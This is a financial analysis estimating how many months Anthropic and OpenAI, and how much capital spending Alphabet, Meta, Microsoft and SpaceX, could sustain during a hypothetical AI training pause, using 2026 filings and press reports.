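Anthropic had $146.6bn of liquidity on 30 September, including bank credit lines, according to UA.News. Excluding its $15bn credit line, it had $131.6bn, almost exactly what it held in June. Its third-quarter operating loss therefore used hardly any cash.

The listing brought in more than the first reports suggested. Anthropic received $79.4bn of the original $81.3bn, and existing shareholders received the rest. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports that the banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised Anthropic's proceeds to $91.6bn. Including the $26bn private sale, the company got about $117bn after fees, which brings its liquid funds to $248.5bn.

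Based on the schedule in its November filing, Anthropic's compute payments average $5.9bn a month until September 2027, then $9.8bn a month until the end of 2030. The remaining $449bn or so is spread over the 15 years to 2045, or $2.5bn a month.

Anthropic's other running costs have to be worked out from its accounts. Revenue of $16.96bn and an operating loss of $567m imply third-quarter costs of $17.5bn. Computing made up about $9.9bn of that, leaving $7.6bn, or $2.5bn a month. Some of this is not cash. For the quarter, thezvi gives an adjusted operating margin of 11%, against a reported margin of −3%, and the gap of about $2.4bn is probably mostly shares given to staff. Without it, these costs are $1.7bn a month. The estimate uses $2bn to be slightly cautious, and adds $0.1bn a month for property and equipment.

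Here is the case in which revenue falls by half, in billions of dollars:

```
until Sept 2027:   5.89 + 2.00 + 0.10 − 2.83 = 5.16 a month
funds after a year:        248.5 − 62.0 = 186.5
from Oct 2027:     9.77 + 2.00 + 0.10 − 2.83 = 9.04 a month
months after the first year:  186.5 ÷ 9.04 = 20.6
runway:                       12 + 20.6 = 32.6
```

The other cases work the same way.

| Anthropic's runway, months | Revenue steady | Down by half | Down by 80% |
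|---|---|---|---|
| Without the listing | 29 | 20 | 17 |
| With the listing | 47 | 33 | 27 |

Spreading the roughly $895bn of commitments evenly over ten years also gives 20 months without the listing and with revenue down by half. The match is a coincidence, because an even spread makes the first year's bills too high and those of the next three years too low.

If revenue held steady, Anthropic would run out of money in September 2030, about $22bn short of what it needs to reach the end of that year, when the scheduled payments drop steeply. Interest on its cash, which these estimates exclude, could cover most or all of the gap. On paper, Anthropic could then survive a pause of any length if its customers stayed for four years with an ageing model, but it would need new computing contracts in the 2030s to keep serving them.

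### OpenAI

OpenAI said it had more than $130bn on its balance sheet at the end of September, Hindustan Times reports. This was presumably in cash and securities. It had raised another $15bn by mid-November, so the estimate uses $145bn.

The estimate uses OpenAI's revenue run rate of $50bn a year, or $4.2bn a month. This is more favorable to the company than its third-quarter sales of $3.3bn a month. OpenAI calculates the run rate by combining revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent use. It reportedly passes 20% of its revenue to Microsoft, which would leave about $3.3bn of the $4.2bn each month.

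OpenAI's operating costs were about $20.9bn in the third quarter, but no public breakdown separates computing from other costs. The estimate assumes $2bn a month in non-computing costs, the same as for Anthropic, plus OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The $2bn may be too low because OpenAI has a much larger consumer business.

The compute payments are even harder to estimate. OpenAI has committed to about $750bn through the end of the decade, and perhaps three-quarters of that, $562bn, is firm if its contracts resemble Anthropic's. Spread evenly, the full $750bn would be $14.7bn a month from the first day. An even spread is very unlikely, because OpenAI's total costs were about $7bn a month in the third quarter. In the table, OpenAI's payments follow Anthropic's pattern, in which about 16% of the payments due by the end of 2030 fall in the first year.

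| OpenAI's runway, months | Revenue steady | Down by half | Down by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm commitments only | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| All commitments | 15 | 13 | 13 |

OpenAI's money would last less than two years even if it kept every customer. Losing most of its sales would shorten that by only a few months, because its bills are so large compared with its sales. OpenAI would have much the same problem if it kept training and stopped growing. To break even from October 2027, it would need over four times its present revenue if it paid only its firm commitments, and about five and a half times if it paid all of them. Anthropic would need about twice its third-quarter revenue.

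### Which assumptions matter most for the labs?

The next table takes the case where revenue falls by half and changes one assumption at a time. The starting figure is 33 months for Anthropic, including the listing, and 16 months for OpenAI, counting only firm commitments.

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 16 |
| Revenue steady instead | 47 | 19 |
| Revenue down by 80% instead | 27 | 15 |
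| Other costs $1bn a month higher | 29 | 15 |
| No money from the November share sales | 20 | 15 |
| Costs stay at the third-quarter level | – | 30 |
| Commitments spread evenly to 2030 | – | 13 |
| Conditional contracts fall away | 41 | – |
| Anthropic leaves SpaceX in mid-2027 | 43 | – |
| Anthropic draws its credit line and all its convertible notes | 43 | – |

Apart from the listing, revenue has the largest effect on how long Anthropic's money would last. If revenue fell by half gradually over the first year instead of on the first day, the money would last only about two months longer.

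The line on conditional contracts comes from Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Of the $895.4bn that Anthropic had committed by then, $213.8bn was subject to termination rights or to conditions that had not yet been met. Only $4.3bn of that $213.8bn is due in the first year. The table assumes that the rest is spread over time like Anthropic's other payments, and that Anthropic ends up paying none of it. That is generous, because many of the conditions concern the suppliers. A contract may lapse if the supplier can't borrow the money, find a site or get a permit, none of which depends on whether Anthropic is training a model.

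The gain from leaving SpaceX is also uncertain because it assumes the payment schedule includes SpaceX's full rent of about $3.1bn a month. If Anthropic counted rent only for the months before it can give notice, the other estimates already leave out most of that rent, so leaving would add little and staying would make the runway shorter than 33 months. The SpaceX contract may also be one of the conditional contracts, so the two gains can't safely be added together.

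Payments will probably rise gradually after September 2027, as new data centres open, rather than jump from $5.9bn to $9.8bn a month. If they rose in a straight line, with the same total paid by the end of 2030, Anthropic's money would last 37 months instead of 33. But Anthropic also expects to pay $150bn to $175bn under agreements with no fixed amount, none of which is in the schedule. If $50bn of that fell due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, its money would last about 30 months.

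How long OpenAI's money would last depends most on when its bills come due. If its costs stayed at their third-quarter level, it would have about 30 months, but it would have to delay most of its new computing to keep them there. If it owed all $750bn in equal monthly amounts, it would have less than ten months, but that would mean its costs more than doubled immediately. The actual figure is therefore probably somewhere in between. If OpenAI published a payment schedule like Anthropic's, that would settle much of the question.

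### How much building would the diversified companies have to cancel?

The table gives the cash figures for the third quarter of 2026 in billions of dollars.

| | Liquid funds | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 265.1 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 82.5 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | – | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |

Microsoft's free cash flow comes from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, and its operating cash flow from IT之家's *微软 2027 财年第一财季营收 922.79 亿美元、同比增 19%* (2026). Operating cash flow exceeds free cash flow by $39.4bn. Microsoft reports a higher capital expenditure of $45.2bn, presumably because that figure includes leased equipment that the company pays for later.

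The shortfall is 18% of capital expenditure at Alphabet and 6% at Meta, so cuts of that size would bring free cash flow to zero. A pause could also reduce income from models. The next table again assumes that this income is a third of cloud revenue at Alphabet, all non-advertising revenue at Meta and a fifth of total revenue at Microsoft. It also assumes that losing sales would not reduce costs or tax.

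| Cut in capital expenditure needed | Model income steady | Down by half | Down by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 18% | 28% | 34% |
| Meta | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Microsoft | none | none | none |

Even in the worst case, Alphabet could keep about two-thirds of its building programme. Microsoft would still have free cash flow of almost $4bn a quarter after losing 80% of its assumed model income. Its third-quarter cash flow looked slightly better than it otherwise would have, since outside suppliers delivered some capacity late and capital expenditure came in $4.8bn below forecast. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue* put Microsoft's expected spending for the following quarter at $50bn. That was still less than the $58.0bn its operations had just brought in.

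These cuts would not cover dividends, which are about $2.7bn a quarter at Alphabet and $1.4bn at Meta. If model income stayed steady, keeping the dividends would raise the necessary cut to about 23% at Alphabet and 10% at Meta.

### What could upset these estimates?

For Alphabet, the result depends mostly on how fast it is building. The third quarter was unusual because the company paid a $5.2bn European fine from 2018, and without it an 8% cut would have been enough. But capital expenditure is rising quickly. Exame (2026) puts it at $132bn for the first nine months of 2026, and Alphabet expected $195bn to $205bn for the year, which leaves $63bn to $73bn for the last quarter. If operations brought in $47.5bn, as they would have in the third quarter without the fine, Alphabet would have to cut that spending by 25% to 35%.

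Alphabet could also cover the gap from its savings without cutting anything. Its $265.1bn would last more than seven years at the third quarter's rate, or 2.5 to 4.25 years at the rate planned for the last quarter of 2026. Some of that money came from lenders and shareholders, who provided $147bn in the first nine months of 2026, according to Exame. Alphabet had $125.1bn of long-term debt by September. Interest cost it $967m in the third quarter, up from $143m a year earlier, but that is still only about 2% of its operating cash flow.

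Meta's $82.5bn of liquid funds could have covered its shortfall for almost ten years. Legal bills could shorten that time more than any loss of AI sales. Meta owes up to $18.6bn under its settlement with the American states' attorneys general, and it would owe another $25bn if it lost its appeal in New Mexico. Paying both from its liquid funds would leave about $39bn, enough for four and a half years at the same rate. The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026) reports that the company also had $80.9bn of long-term debt, almost as much as its liquid funds.

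Meta's October share offerings would strengthen its position. Meta planned to sell about $35bn of shares, but $22.5bn of that was under agreements that initially bring it no cash, according to Meta (2026).

Meta and Alphabet would find it harder to cut spending they had already committed to. Meta's future commitments are about $825bn, close to six years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, and Alphabet's are larger. But the cuts needed are modest. Meta would have to free up about $2bn a quarter, a small part of its budget, and could probably do so by delaying a few orders.

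### SpaceX

SpaceX's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $19.6bn, about twice its operating cash flow of $9.6bn, so it would have had to cut that spending by 51% to break even. X, Grok and Cursor together brought in less than $3.8bn. If that income had fallen by half, the necessary cut would have been at most 61%, and if it had fallen by 80%, at most 67%.

Hargreaves Lansdown puts SpaceX's net cash at $51.0bn, after debts and leases. SpaceX's liquid funds must be larger, so this is a cautious estimate. At the third quarter's rate of spending, the money would last about 15 months. It would last five or six months if capital expenditure rose to the $35bn to $40bn that SpaceX forecast for the fourth quarter and operations brought in no more than before.

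How long SpaceX's money lasts therefore depends much more on how fast it builds than on whether xAI alone pauses. Hargreaves Lansdown thinks that, on an optimistic view, SpaceX could pay for its own expansion by 2028.

### Why a lab can't use its last dollar

A lab would be in serious financial trouble before it ran out of cash. CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that some kinds of default could make a large part of Anthropic's lease obligations payable immediately. The same default could limit its use of the Broadcom loan just when it needed the money. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. If it always had to keep $30bn in reserve, its money would last 29 months instead of 33.

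The convertible notes are also less useful in a crisis than their size suggests. If Anthropic missed its revenue conditions, it would pay the higher interest rate on Broadcom's notes, and holders could exchange them for shares at 85% of the market price. Exchanging $42bn of notes would give holders shares worth about $49bn, and existing shareholders would bear the difference.

A paused lab also needs money to restart, because its bills continue while it finishes a new model and wins back customers. If that took a year and revenue stayed at half its old level throughout, Anthropic would have to resume training after about 21 months instead of 33. OpenAI would have to resume after about four months if it had to pay only its firm commitments, or after little more than one month if it had to pay all of them. A lab could shorten the restart by preparing data and testing its training software during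 the pause, but it could not know in advance how long customers would wait.

### A long runway doesn't make a pause cheap

Suppose that if Anthropic kept training, its monthly revenue would double over the next year and then stay at that level. It would take in about $237bn over two years. If a two-year pause halved its revenue instead, it would take in $68bn. The pause would cost it about $170bn in sales, but it would still have enough money for nine more months.

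In that case, the listing added 13 months to Anthropic's runway but did not reduce the $170bn. Anthropic's shareholders would lose less if the company had to end the pause sooner, so a bigger reserve can make a pause more expensive by allowing it to last longer.

Alphabet would face no deadline for running out of money. If it lost 80% of the model income assumed here, it would forgo about $8bn a quarter, or nearly $100bn over three years, but it could keep paying its bills throughout by building less. Those figures exclude any harm to search and any growth that better models would have brought to its cloud business.
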